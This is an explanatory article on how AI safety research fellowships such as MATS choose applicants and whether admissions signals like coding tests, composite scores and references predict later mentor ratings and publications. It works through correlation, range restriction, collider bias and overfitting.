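# What admissions signals predict later success in AI safety research

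## How AI safety fellowships choose applicants

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. In an AI safety research fellowship, people who are mostly new to the field carry out a research project under an experienced mentor, typically aiming to produce a paper or something close to one. Fellowships typically last two to five months and provide a stipend and often money for computing. They can also lead to jobs, since many mentors work at the companies and institutes that hire in the field.

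MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is one of the largest AI safety fellowships and, by its own count, has supported over 500 researchers since late 2021. Fellows, most of them in Berkeley or London, spend about twelve weeks on their projects, and roughly three quarters continue into a funded extension of six to twelve months. Each fellow joins a stream, which is a mentor or team of mentors with its own research agenda. Each stream ranks applicants and selects its own fellows. Cohort 10.0, in summer 2026, was the largest up to then, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors planned, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*.

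Other programs work similarly. The AI company Anthropic runs the four-month Anthropic Fellows Program, which it says has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Pivotal Research brings about 25 fellows at a time to London for nine weeks.

### From 2,200 applications to about 120 offers

Admissions for cohort 10.0 ran in three stages. In the first, applicants described their background, experience and motivation, and picked one or more research tracks, such as empirical work (experiments on AI systems), theory or policy. A large language model then screened the forms and removed the applicants who clearly fell below a minimum bar, about one in ten.

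The second stage made the deepest cut. A language model graded the remaining applicants' materials against written rubrics. On the empirical track, which three quarters of all applicants had picked, MATS merged the grades into one weighted score, the application composite, and the high scorers advanced. In the third stage applicants chose which streams to apply to, and the streams took over. They set work tests, held interviews and sent back ranked lists. People near the top of a list got offers, and 63 people lower down went on a waitlist. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* has the counts:

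| Point reached in cohort 10.0 | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached stream review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Drew a work test, interview or other interest from a stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Appeared on at least one stream's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

This table shows 804 people reaching stream review, but the text around it says roughly 600. Special pathways for advancing applicants may explain part of the gap. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* lists 14 people who advanced on a very high coding-test score and 133 whom MATS added because a language model had recommended them for particular streams. The figure of 600 may also cover only the empirical track, where the table's source counts 638 people at stream review. MATS's *A1 — Does the composite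 score predict stream rankings?* counts 791 for the same track and stage, apparently because it includes anyone with a stream application on file.

### Where the admissions data come from

Mismatches like this appear repeatedly in MATS (2026), a set of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026 with no named author. It was published on a website separate from MATS's main one and appears to be an internal evaluation that a language model helped to write. One of its method notes cites a CLAUDE.md file, which programmers use to give instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant. The data are unusually rich, covering applications, mentors' evaluations, publication lists and an alumni survey from cohorts 6.0 to 10.0. The purpose was to help design the autumn 2026 round. MATS does not appear to have published the analyses in any other form by early December 2026.

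Some of the summary sentences contradict their own tables. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* concludes that the share of applicants whose highest degree is a bachelor's has grown, but its table shows that share falling from 44% to 35%. The tables are more reliable, but they also have limits. Mentors evaluated only about 75 to 105 fellows in each cohort, and many calculations use fewer because some fellows lack a test score or other data. The analyses also make no overall correction for the number of comparisons, so a few of the relationships will look strong by chance. A pattern that recurs in several cohorts is therefore more trustworthy than a strong relationship found in only one.

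### How the process has changed

At MATS, each stream reviewed its own applicants in cohorts 7.0 and 8.0, cohort 9.0 added a partial central review, and cohort 10.0 made application review central, according to MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*. This chronology is approximate, since other tables in the set contain central review scores for 8.0. In July 2025 MATS was still telling applicants that mentors would judge them mainly on each stream's own form, and that coding screens and interviews varied by stream.

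In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant to the summer 2024 round describes spending 31 hours on the process. The applicant wrote answers for 13 of 40 mentors, was invited to interview by 12, and was accepted by five. Some interviewers wanted to brainstorm research ideas, while others asked nothing and offered to answer questions. An acceptance in those years therefore reflects a particular mentor's judgment and selection method, and two similar applicants could have been assessed in quite different ways.

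Mentors still make the final choice under central review. In MATS cohort 10.0, central review determined which applicants reached mentors, who then decided whom to admit. The same holds for the winter 2027 round, in which MATS gives empirical applicants standardized assessments before they apply to streams, then matches applicants with mentors using both groups' rankings.

Competition has grown. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The later figure counts everyone who filed a first-stage form. Among people who completed every stage, the rate was about 7%, which is consistent with other records showing 98 researchers in the program and 1,454 completed applications. The 5.7% rate for cohort 10.0 may not mean that competition eased slightly, because it counts offers and because MATS had shortened the application form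 that year, which may have changed who finished one. Pivotal Research reports a rate of about 3% for itself and 1 to 5% for similar programs.

### What programs ask for, and why

A signal here is anything a program knows about an applicant at admission, and an outcome is a later measure of success that the signal is supposed to predict. Fellowships collect broadly similar signals, though in different orders. For its 2026 cohorts, Anthropic began with an application and reference check, then used technical assessments and interviews, and finished with a research discussion.

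Of the signals in an application, publications and earlier research projects most closely resemble the work a fellowship hopes to get. An applicant who has taken a project from a question to a finished paper has shown that they can complete research, although a paper also depends on supervisors, co-authors and how many years the applicant has had to write one.

Coding tests make sense because much of an empirical project is programming, and a fellow who programs slowly will not run many experiments in twelve weeks. After its winter 2023–24 program, MATS planned to screen more applicants for software engineering ability, and it used a commercial test from CodeSignal in cohorts 7.0 to 9.0.

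Fellowships now tend to put less weight on degrees and grades, although these reflect years of sustained work and often mathematics that can't be taught in a summer. Anthropic doesn't require a PhD, machine learning experience or published papers. When OpenAI (2026) announced its own safety fellowship, it said it prioritized research ability, technical judgment and execution over specific credentials.

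Most programs ask for references. A referee may have watched the applicant work for months, which gives them evidence no test can provide. But applicants pick their own referees, and few will pick someone likely to criticize them. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* explains that the program sends referees a form with its own questions instead of asking for a letter. This should at least make the answers easier to compare.

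Interviews and work tests let mentors see how an applicant handles the kind of problem they would be working on. Reviewers' scores turn a résumé and some short essays into numbers that a program can sort. Other signals are meant to capture judgment and motivation. MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* examines three that cohort 10.0 collected: a test of research taste (roughly, a sense of which research is worth doing), the extent of an applicant's earlier involvement in AI safety, and the way the applicant ranked different risks from AI. A program that aims to produce long-term researchers has reason to ask about more than skill, because a skilled person with little interest in the subject might do well for twelve weeks and then leave the field.

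### Three ways to measure a forecast

All of these rationales are plausible, and plausibility is cheap. Checking them takes some statistics, and three measures do most of the work.

A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 for how closely two measures move together. The MATS analyses mostly use the rank version, Spearman's rho (ρ), which looks only at the order of the scores. Suppose five fellows finish 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th on a test, and the same five people come 2nd, 1st, 4th, 3rd and 5th in their mentors' opinion. Take the difference between each fellow's two places, square it, and add up the results: 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 4. For n fellows without ties,

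ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

Two identical orders give 1, two exactly opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders average 0.

R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a signal, or a set of signals, accounts for. Suppose four fellows have ratings of 6, 8, 7 and 9, and only the last two had publications at admission. The average rating is 7.5, and the squared distances from it add up to 5. If we instead measure each rating from its own group's average, which is 7 without publications and 8 with them, the total falls to 4. Publications therefore account for one fifth of the variation, so R² is 0.2. The other four fifths come from something else, such as the project, the mentor or luck.

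The figure for real fellows is often about this size. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined several signals to explain differences in mentor ratings. A mentor rating is the average of four scores that a mentor gives a fellow for work during the program. The R² was 0.08 in cohort 7.0, 0.34 in 8.0 and 0.26 in 9.0. The paper's summary puts the share explained at under 25%, but that is true only of cohort 7.0. All three figures are probably too high, because MATS measured the fit on the same fellows it had used to build the formula.

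AUC (area under the curve) suits outcomes with only two values, such as getting an offer or not. It is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen non-success. Suppose two applicants with test scores of 80 and 60 got offers, and three with scores of 70, 50 and 40 did not. There are six ways to pair an applicant who got an offer with one who did not. The one with the offer scored higher in every pair except 60 against 70, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect signal gives 1.

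### Getting in and doing well

A high AUC can be uninformative if the outcome is admission itself. If a program admits people partly on a test score, the score will predict admission even if the test measures nothing of value. The MATS application composite is a small-scale example. MATS calculated that, across all empirical applicants to cohort 10.0, the composite predicted with an AUC of 0.82 which applicants the streams would rank. But MATS had used the composite to screen out most low scorers before they reached the streams. Among applicants who reached stream review, the AUC was 0.68. The composite still agreed somewhat with the streams' choices, but much of its apparent success came from MATS's own screening.

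A signal that predicts admission may not predict good work afterward. In cohort 9.0, the coding test predicted who got an offer with an AUC of 0.78, according to MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*. Among the 71 fellows with both a test score and a mentor rating, the correlation between the two was only 0.02. The test may still predict good work, since comparing only people who got in can hide a real relationship. Studies of selection often focus on predicting admission because every applicant has an admission decision, but only a few ever have a performance to measure.

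For cohort 10.0, admission is the only outcome with public data, because the program was just starting when the analyses came out. It was due to finish in August 2026, so MATS may well have mentor ratings for it by now, but none seem to be public. The public MATS data can therefore show later performance only for fellows admitted under the older procedures, when streams did most of the choosing.

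## How later success is measured

Judging whether a signal works requires choosing an outcome for it to predict. The most important outcome for an AI safety fellowship is whether its fellows make advanced AI less dangerous, but nobody can observe that within a few years of the program, if ever. Programs instead record mentors' ratings of fellows' work, whether fellows published, reviewers' grades for a research plan, and where fellows went to work afterward. Job information comes mostly from voluntary surveys, such as MATS's 2025 survey, whose 123 respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful alumni. Records of mentor ratings, publications and plan grades are more complete, but the plan grades are almost unrelated to the other two.

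### Four scores or one

A mentor rating is based on four scores: domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment (roughly, how far the fellow shares the aim of reducing risks from AI). Ratings run from about 1 to 10. If a fellow has several evaluations, MATS averages them.

Four scores need not contain four separate pieces of information. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* checked this with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from fellow to fellow, then the weighted sum that captures most of what is left, and so on. Each of these sums is a factor. If the four dimensions were unrelated, every factor would carry 25% of the variation, and if they always moved together the first factor would carry all of it. The table gives the actual shares, along with average ratings from MATS's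 *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*

| Cohort | Fellows rated | First factor | Second factor | Other two factors | Average rating | Share rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 95 | 62% | 21% | 17% | 7.20 | 22% |
| 7.0 | 76 | 60% | 23% | 16% | 7.34 | 33% |
| 8.0 | 106 | 66% | 22% | 12% | 7.16 | 25% |
| 9.0 | 93 | 69% | 21% | 10% | 7.52 | 40% |

The first factor is close to a plain average of the four dimensions. Its weights range from 0.44 to 0.53 across all the cohorts, and equal weights would be 0.5 each. The share of the variance it explains also roughly indicates how correlated the dimensions are. If every pair of dimensions had the same correlation r, that share would be (1 + 3r)/4, so a share of 60% implies a correlation of about 0.47 and a share of 69% implies about 0.59. Fellows who do well on one dimension tend to do well on the others, but there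 are many exceptions.

MATS overstates its findings when it concludes that predicting the overall rating is essentially the same as predicting any single dimension. If MATS first put the scores on a common scale, the correlation between a dimension and the first, general factor is the dimension's weight times the square root of four times the factor's share. For mission alignment in cohort 7.0, this is 0.45 × √2.4, or about 0.70. Squaring that gives 0.49, so about half of the variation in mission alignment was unrelated to the general factor. The second factor accounts for 21 to 23% of the variation (10 to 15% according to the summary sentence), nearly as much as a fully independent dimension would.

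The second factor may separate technical ability from engagement with AI risk, but the evidence is weak. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that coding-test scores in cohort 8.0 had correlations of −0.33 with both AI safety knowledge and mission alignment, but only −0.12 with domain skill and −0.08 with research execution. This gap was smaller in cohort 7.0 and had mostly disappeared by cohort 9.0.

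MATS attributes the large general factor to a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of a person influences every specific score. For example, a mentor who likes how a project turned out may rate the fellow's safety knowledge highly without having seen much of it. But real general ability would produce the same pattern. Someone who understands why a problem matters may choose better experiments, and someone who cares about the aim may work harder and learn more. Differences in how strictly mentors grade would also produce it, because a mentor who gives everyone high marks raises all four scores together. After its summer 2023 program, MATS said that mentors' judgments were not consistent with one another because mentors had different standards and priorities.

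Principal component analysis can't distinguish between these explanations, but comparing scores from separate raters could. If one mentor's score for a fellow's research execution still correlated with a second mentor's independent score for the same fellow's safety knowledge, a halo effect in one mentor's ratings could not be the cause. Some fellows have more than one evaluation, so MATS may have the data for a small version of this test.

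When a signal has no correlation with mentor ratings, the interpretation depends on what the ratings measure. If they capture general ability, the signal is probably a poor one. If they mostly capture whether the mentor liked the fellow, the signal might be fine and the ratings might be a poor measure of success. Ratings are also weak evidence because mentors usually rate fellows they chose themselves, and most people are reluctant to conclude that they chose badly.

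Average ratings have varied little between cohorts, from 7.16 to 7.52, while within cohort 9.0 alone the middle half of fellows ranged from 6.75 to 8.25. The share of fellows rated 8 or higher appears to vary more, partly because many fellows are rated just below 8 and a small increase moves them above the threshold. Cohort 9.0, the first with some central review, has the highest figures, but it is only one cohort and can be compared only with earlier years under different mentors.

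Mentors probably judge fellows against others they have recently supervised and against what employers currently expect, so the average rating could stay the same even if fellows improved from one cohort to the next. This makes the ratings more useful for comparing fellows within a cohort than for comparing cohorts.

### Papers and the time they take

Publications have the advantage of not depending on one mentor's opinion. MATS tracks the papers and citations of fellows from cohort 5.0 onward, and its *Do application features predict post-program publications?* breaks the counts down by each fellow's latest phase. Labels such as 6.1 appear to mark the funded extension that follows the main program. In cohort 8, 75 of 96 fellows fall under 8.1, which matches the roughly three quarters who usually continue. The last column below combines the two groups.

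| Latest phase | Fellows | With at least one paper | Median papers | Average citations | Share with a paper, whole cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 26 | 54% | 1 | 41.7 | 65% |
| 5.1 | 25 | 76% | 1 | 45.9 | |
| 6.0 | 42 | 62% | 1 | 33.0 | 76% |
| 6.1 | 33 | 94% | 3 | 37.8 | |
| 7.0 | 27 | 70% | 2 | 10.3 | 77% |
| 7.1 | 46 | 80% | 2 | 18.9 | |
| 8.0 | 21 | 48% | 0 | 0.9 | 59% |
| 8.1 | 75 | 63% | 1 | 8.3 | |
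| 9.0 | 87 | 14% | 0 | 2.2 | 14% |

The lower shares for recent cohorts in the last column partly reflect how little time those fellows had to publish. When MATS compiled the table, fellows from cohort 9.0 had had only about six months, and those from cohort 6.0 about two years. A twelve-week project may need months of further experiments before anyone writes it up, and peer review takes months more. Cohorts 6 and 7, which had more time, have nearly identical shares. Time doesn't explain all the differences, however, since cohort 5 had the most time and has a lower share than either.

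Citations accumulate even more slowly, so the averages fall even more steeply. Citation counts are also very uneven, so one famous paper can raise the average for a group of 25 people.

A fair comparison would give every cohort the same window, such as by counting only papers that appeared within a year of the program's end. Without dates for the papers, the next best option is to compare fellows only with others in their own cohort. That removes the head start earlier cohorts have, but the outcome being measured still differs between cohorts. In cohort 9.0, the successes are the 12 people who published within about six months, and some of them may have joined a project that was nearly finished. A signal that predicts quick publication in that group may not predict who will have published after two years.

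In every cohort with an extension, fellows who took part in it were more likely to have a paper. The extra months and money surely help. But MATS grants extensions partly on the mentor's endorsement, so the fellows who continue may also be stronger ones who would have published more anyway. The figures don't show how much of the difference comes from each factor.

Counting papers misses much of what fellows produce. In *MATS alumni impact analysis*, a survey that MATS published in 2024, 68% of respondents had published alignment work during or since the program. The most common kind of publication, at 45%, was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI safety takes place. Paper counts also omit software that other researchers use, advice to governments, new organizations, and work inside companies that keep their results private. They credit everyone on a ten-author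 paper, including people who did little.

A paper does not have to matter for safety, and some mentors have discouraged fellows from aiming for one. After the summer 2023 program, MATS reported that some mentors told fellows to change direction often to develop better judgment about what to work on. A fellow who followed that advice could become a better researcher as a result but finish the program without a publication.

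### Grades for research plans

Partway through the program, MATS fellows write a research plan, and reviewers grade it. In earlier cohorts the plan had to describe a danger from AI, explain how the research could reduce it, and set out a practical schedule. If those grades predicted later success, a program could use them as an early measure that doesn't depend on the mentor or take two years to collect.

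They mostly don't track it. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (the initials are MATS's names for the plan in different cohorts) compared the grades with mentor ratings and with publications:

| Cohort | Correlation with mentor rating | Fellows in that comparison | Correlation with having a paper | Correlation with number of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.23 | 72 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
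| 8.0 | 0.11 | 98 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| 9.0 | 0.06 | 86 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The correlations with publication are near zero, and two of the six are negative, although the summary describes them as modest but generally positive. The decline in the correlation with mentor ratings, from 0.23 to 0.06, is no larger than ordinary noise. With samples this small, chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.1 in either direction, and the difference between two such correlations by about 0.16. MATS draws attention to the decline, noting that grades from the newest and most ambitious scheme correlated least with the mentors' ratings, but it is safer to say that the link was weak throughout.

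Several things could explain why reviewers and mentors didn't agree more. Reviewers saw a document, while mentors saw weeks of work, and someone can write a persuasive case for a project and then run the experiments badly, or the reverse. Effort probably varied too. In summer 2023 some fellows neglected the plan because they weren't seeking an extension or already had funding, and some mentors told them to get on with their research instead. A low grade for one of these fellows is weak evidence about ability. Still, the lack of agreement is surprising, because two of the four mentor dimensions concern safety knowledge and commitment to the mission, and a plan built around a danger from AI ought to reveal both.

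### A signal can predict one outcome and miss another

When two outcomes are almost unrelated, success in predicting one is no guide to predicting the other. Take a signal with a correlation of 0.5 with mentor ratings, which would be excellent by the standards of this field, and use cohort 9.0's figure of 0.06 for the link between mentor ratings and plan grades. For any three measures, two of the correlations set limits on the third. Here the limits are

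0.5 × 0.06 ± √((1 − 0.5²) × (1 − 0.06²)) = 0.03 ± 0.86.

The signal's correlation with plan grades could be anywhere from −0.83 to 0.89. The extremes are unlikely in practice, but the arithmetic gives no reason to expect a positive correlation. The formula is for ordinary correlations, though the same point applies to rank correlations.

Mentors distinguish between kinds of success when a program asks them to. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, they thought that 77% of the 56 fellows they evaluated could achieve a first-author paper at a top conference within the next year, 41% could get a job offer from the safety team of an AI company, and 16% could found a new safety research organization. A program that wants founders would presumably look for different people from one that wants conference papers, and could reasonably use an admissions signal that the other ignores.

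### Are fellows getting better or worse?

Commenters disagreed about how to measure success under Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). Kidd, who co-leads MATS, wrote that the program's bar had risen with every cohort for four years. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, replied that the quality of the median participant had obviously been falling for the last few cohorts. Habryka said that half of the people finishing the program could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. Habryka granted that they might be better machine learning researchers than the early fellows, but considered them worse contributors to the field.

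Kidd replied that the acceptance rate had dropped sharply since 2022, and that the share of prospective mentors MATS accepted had fallen from 100% to 27%. Mentor ratings, job placements and coding-test scores had all consistently increased.

The averages MATS later compiled give little support to Kidd's claim about mentor ratings. By the time of the exchange, cohorts 6.0, 7.0 and 8.0 had finished with flat averages of 7.20, 7.34 and 7.16. The average rose to 7.52 afterward. Kidd may have been thinking of earlier cohorts, or of individual scores rather than the average.

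Habryka did not find falling acceptance rates reassuring because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim at it. As a fellowship grows more prestigious, more applicants learn what it rewards and adapt to fit, including people who mainly want a well-paid job in machine learning. More competition would make that problem worse. Habryka also suspected that ratings would rise simply because MATS had recruited more mentors who wanted machine learning skill and had become better at supplying it. Kidd said this was basically correct. More and more mentors did care mainly about carrying out research, which Kidd considered a good thing.

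Kidd and Habryka agreed on more of the facts than their tone suggests, and they disagreed largely about what fellows are for. Kidd argued that mentors know what their projects need, and that most of the technical mentors Habryka respects also look for research ability first and think people can learn strategy on the job. Another participant in the wider debate argued that experienced researchers already have more good ideas than they have time to test. If so, the field needs people who can run experiments well. A fellow can build a tool that makes AI systems safer without a worked-out view of how a catastrophe would happen. Kidd also thought the share of fellows with a gift for linking theory to new research directions had probably fallen, but that their number had probably risen because the program had grown so much.

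Habryka argues that a fellowship has no control over its alumni, so what they do with the skills it gave them depends on their motives and understanding. Skilled people without a strong view of the danger will tend to follow money and prestige, which may lead them to a team making AI more powerful. One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders*, who helped at recruitment workshops between 2018 and 2020, recalled that the participant they most clearly won over to AI safety left a job a few months later to work on capabilities at OpenAI. This is a single anecdote, but measuring success by papers or mentor ratings would miss this kind of failure. Habryka added that large organizations want people to carry out existing plans, and that a training program serving them will produce few people able to decide what the plans should be. On this view, even mentors who do good research may not know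 what the field most needs.

There is little evidence on whether fellows understand the risk less well than they used to. Kidd thought the claim about half of them was wrong. A participant in both cohort 4.0 and cohort 8.0 said that some people in 8.0 had apparently never thought much about existential risk, but most were very concerned about it. This participant guessed that quality had slipped slightly, and remembered more outstanding people in 4.0 but also more very weak ones. If a few exceptional researchers do most of the good, a cohort like 4.0 could be worth more than one with a higher average. Another commenter suggested that any change happened because the people who had been interested in AI safety for years applied to the first cohorts, leaving fewer of them for the later, larger ones.

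Low enthusiasm for strategy isn't new, though. In summer 2023, about a quarter of fellows skipped all of the discussion groups in MATS's introductory safety course. The following winter, about half said they would have preferred fewer discussions of AI strategy. These fellows may still have been able to explain the risk, since people who already know the arguments have less reason to attend, and one fellow complained that the discussions were too basic.

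Mentor ratings could help here because they cover safety knowledge and mission alignment, which are much closer to what Habryka cares about than research execution is. But MATS compares cohorts only on the average of all four dimensions, so a rise in technical scores could hide a fall in the others. It would be more informative to show the trend for each dimension separately, using only mentors who took part in several cohorts. A former fellow has proposed testing applicants on the basic arguments about AI risk without access to the internet or a language model. Giving the same test to every cohort at the end of the program would show whether Habryka is right about what fellows know, though Kidd could still argue that they are better researchers.

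## Why data on admitted people alone can mislead

MATS had mentor ratings for 71 of the 924 applicants to cohort 9.0 who had a coding-test score. Most of the others never entered the program, so nobody knows how their work would have turned out. Admissions decisions are about the whole pool, but the relationship between an admissions signal and later success can be much weaker among fellows than among applicants, or even reversed.

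### Range restriction

A correlation weakens when an analysis includes only people with similar, high scores. This effect is called range restriction. Suppose a signal has a correlation of 0.5 with performance across the whole applicant pool, so it accounts for a quarter of the variation in performance. A program admits the 10% of applicants who score highest on it. If scores follow a bell curve, their standard deviation (a measure of spread) is only 0.411 times as large among the admitted people as in the whole pool. The variance, which is the standard deviation squared, is 0.169 times as large.

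Everything else that affects performance, such as persistence, luck and the choice of project, varies as much among admitted people as in the pool. If the variance of performance in the pool is set to 1, the signal contributes 0.25 × 0.169 = 0.042 to the variance among admitted people, and everything else contributes 0.75. The signal therefore accounts for 0.042/0.792, or about 5%, of the variance in their performance. The new correlation is the square root of that share, 0.23.

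Admitting the top half of applicants would already cause most of the drop in correlation, cutting it to 0.33, while admitting only the top 5% would cut it to 0.21. The signal would still be just as useful, because a given difference in scores would still go with the same average difference in performance. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) illustrates this with 5,000 cases. Keeping only the cases in the top half on a predictor left the line relating it to the outcome unchanged, while the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.40.

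The effect also appears outside simulations. *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?* (Weissman, 2019) cites a Swedish experiment in which the correlation between two parts of a driving test fell by more than half when researchers counted only the people who had passed the first part. It also cites a psychology program that ignored the GRE, a standardized test for graduate school, when it admitted students. GRE scores there correlated at 0.55 to 0.70 with performance in classes on statistics, assessment and research methods, far higher than is usual in programs that select on the GRE.

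Statisticians can try to reverse the loss. The usual formula, Thorndike's Case 2, appears in R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range*. With r for the correlation among admitted people, and u for the standard deviation of the signal in the pool divided by its standard deviation among admitted people, it is

correlation in the pool = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²).

In the example u is 1/0.411 = 2.43, so the formula gives

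(2.43 × 0.231) / √(1 − 0.053 + 5.91 × 0.053) = 0.561/1.123 = 0.50.

The formula recovers the right answer here because the example uses the exact correlation among admitted people. A real program can only estimate that correlation. With 60 fellows, a correlation of 0.23 has a 95% interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) from about −0.02 to 0.46. Applying the formula to both ends gives −0.06 to 0.78. The formula corrects the estimate for selection but adds no information, so the interval gets wider.

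A study of 60 fellows would therefore get an interval that includes zero more than half the time, even though the signal is excellent. The study would need about 145 fellows to have an 80% chance of detecting the signal. As Weissman points out, researchers often confuse failing to rule out zero with showing that the true value is zero.

MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compares the application composite with scores on a work test that MATS had not designed. Among 87 applicants to cohort 10.0, the correlation was 0.05, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.26. MATS calls the result null but warns of "severe range restriction", because all 87 had already passed several cuts. If their composite scores were as tightly bunched as those in the example above, the top of that interval would correspond to a correlation of about 0.55 in the pool. The result is therefore compatible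 with either a useless composite or a very good one.

### Collider bias

Most programs admit people on several qualities at once, which causes a different problem. Height helps in basketball, but *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests* (Huber, Cohen and Staub, 2022) found no significant correlation between height and points scored among 540 NBA players, or between height and a broader measure of how much a player contributed to winning. The players ranged from 5'9" to 7'3", so a lack of variety in height can't explain the result.

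A short player gets into the NBA only by being exceptional in other ways, such as coordination or fitness, while a very tall player can get in with less of these. Short NBA players therefore have other strengths that make up for their height, but this doesn't mean teams should ignore height when they recruit.

This is collider bias, a false or distorted relation between two traits that appears when an analysis includes only people selected on both. The name comes from causal diagrams, in which arrows from the two traits collide at their shared effect, in this case admission.

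The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let coding and research skill be independent in the applicant pool, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and let

performance = 0.3 × coding + 0.6 × research skill + noise,

where the noise has a variance of 0.55. The variance of performance is then 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.55 = 1, and the correlations with performance in the pool are simply 0.30 for coding and 0.60 for research skill.

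Now the program admits the top 10% on coding plus research skill. As before, this shrinks the variance of the sum to 0.169 times its old value, but it leaves the variance of the difference between the two skills unchanged. Coding is half the sum plus half the difference, and research skill is half the sum minus half the difference, so each has a variance of (1 + 0.169)/2 = 0.585 among admitted people. Their covariance, which is a correlation before scaling, is (0.169 − 1)/2 = −0.415. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of −0.415/0.585 = −0.71 between two skills that were unrelated in the pool.

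The covariance between coding and performance becomes

0.3 × 0.585 + 0.6 × (−0.415) = −0.074,

and since performance now has a variance of 0.664, the correlation is −0.074/√(0.585 × 0.664) = −0.12.

| Correlation | In the pool | Among the admitted 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Coding with research skill | 0 | −0.71 |
| Research skill with performance | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Coding with performance | 0.30 | −0.12 |
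| Coding with performance, if coding had no effect at all | 0 | −0.35 |

In this example, better coding improves every fellow's work, but the fellows who code better perform slightly worse on average because they tend to be weaker researchers. A program that looked only at data on its fellows might start to favor weak coders.

Selection doesn't have to be strong to create a negative correlation between unrelated qualities. Weissman derives that if a program admits everyone who is above average on the sum of two independent, equally weighted qualities, the correlation between them among those admitted is −1/(π − 1), or −0.47. Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007) got the same value by simulation in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*.

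A signal's correlation with performance among admitted people also depends on how much weight the program gave it. The program in the example gave coding and research skill equal weight, although research skill mattered twice as much. If it had given research skill double weight, coding would have had a correlation of 0.07 with performance among the fellows instead of −0.12. Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, found the same pattern by simulating 100,000 applicants to graduate school, of whom 23% got in. Test scores and research experience were equally important, and each had a correlation of 0.50 with performance in the pool. When the simulated committee weighted them equally, both correlations fell to about 0.2 among the admitted. When it used a sum that gave the test double weight, the correlation was 0.03 for the test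 and 0.43 for experience.

A weak correlation among fellows may therefore mean that a program already gives a signal as much weight as it deserves, or more. Small notes that a strong correlation may mean the signal deserves more weight. Neither result shows how well admissions would work if the program dropped the signal.

Huber and colleagues go further and argue that a correlation of zero among admitted people is evidence that a test works. If selectors trade a useless test off against qualities that matter, people who got in mainly on their test scores will do badly, and the correlation will be negative, as the last row of the table shows. A correlation of zero is higher than that, so the test must be predicting something.

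The logic is sound, but a fellowship would struggle to use it. It assumes that the selectors weighed the test against other, valid signals. Huber and colleagues found that a useless test could show no correlation if the program used it only as a cutoff and never showed the scores to the people making the final choice. They say their argument applies even when schools reject only 5% of applicants, but they simulated ten million applicants. In the worked example, rejecting the bottom 5% would give a useless coding test a correlation of just −0.06, and a program would need around 2,000 admitted people to distinguish that from zero.

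Pooling different programs can also hide the negative correlation, as Huber and colleagues acknowledge, and MATS pools dozens of streams. If the streams that attract the best coders also give the most support, or have the most generous raters, even a useless test could look harmless or helpful. The near-zero correlations between coding-test scores and mentor ratings at MATS are therefore poor evidence against the test, but they don't show that it works either.

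### Small samples and flattering fits

Range restriction and collider bias usually make a signal look worse than it is. Combining many signals in one formula has the opposite effect, because the formula will fit some of the noise in the data. If k useless predictors go into a formula for n people, the expected R² is about

k/(n − 1).

Once the average rating is known, the ratings of n people can vary in n − 1 independent ways. A useless predictor will therefore appear to explain 1/(n − 1) of the variation on average, and k useless predictors will appear to explain k/(n − 1). With 61 fellows, ten random numbers for each would appear to explain about 17% of the variation in their ratings, and sixty would appear to explain all of it.

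Chance alone could explain the R² of 0.08 that MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports for mentor ratings in cohort 7.0. The formula seems to have used five signals for 57 fellows, and five useless signals would give an average R² of 5/56, or 0.09. In cohort 9.0, there were apparently nine signals and 55 fellows, so useless signals would average 0.17. The reported figure is 0.26, and chance alone would produce one that high about one time in ten. The 0.34 in cohort 8.0 is much harder to attribute to chance.

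Shrinkage is the drop in a formula's accuracy when it moves from the people whose data shaped it to new people. A common allowance for it is

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1)/(n − k − 1),

which reduces the figure for cohort 9.0 from 0.26 to 0.12. Even that may be too generous. Adjusted R² estimates how well the best possible weights would do, and nobody can find the best possible weights with 55 fellows. It also makes no allowance for an analyst who tries several formulas and reports the one that fits best.

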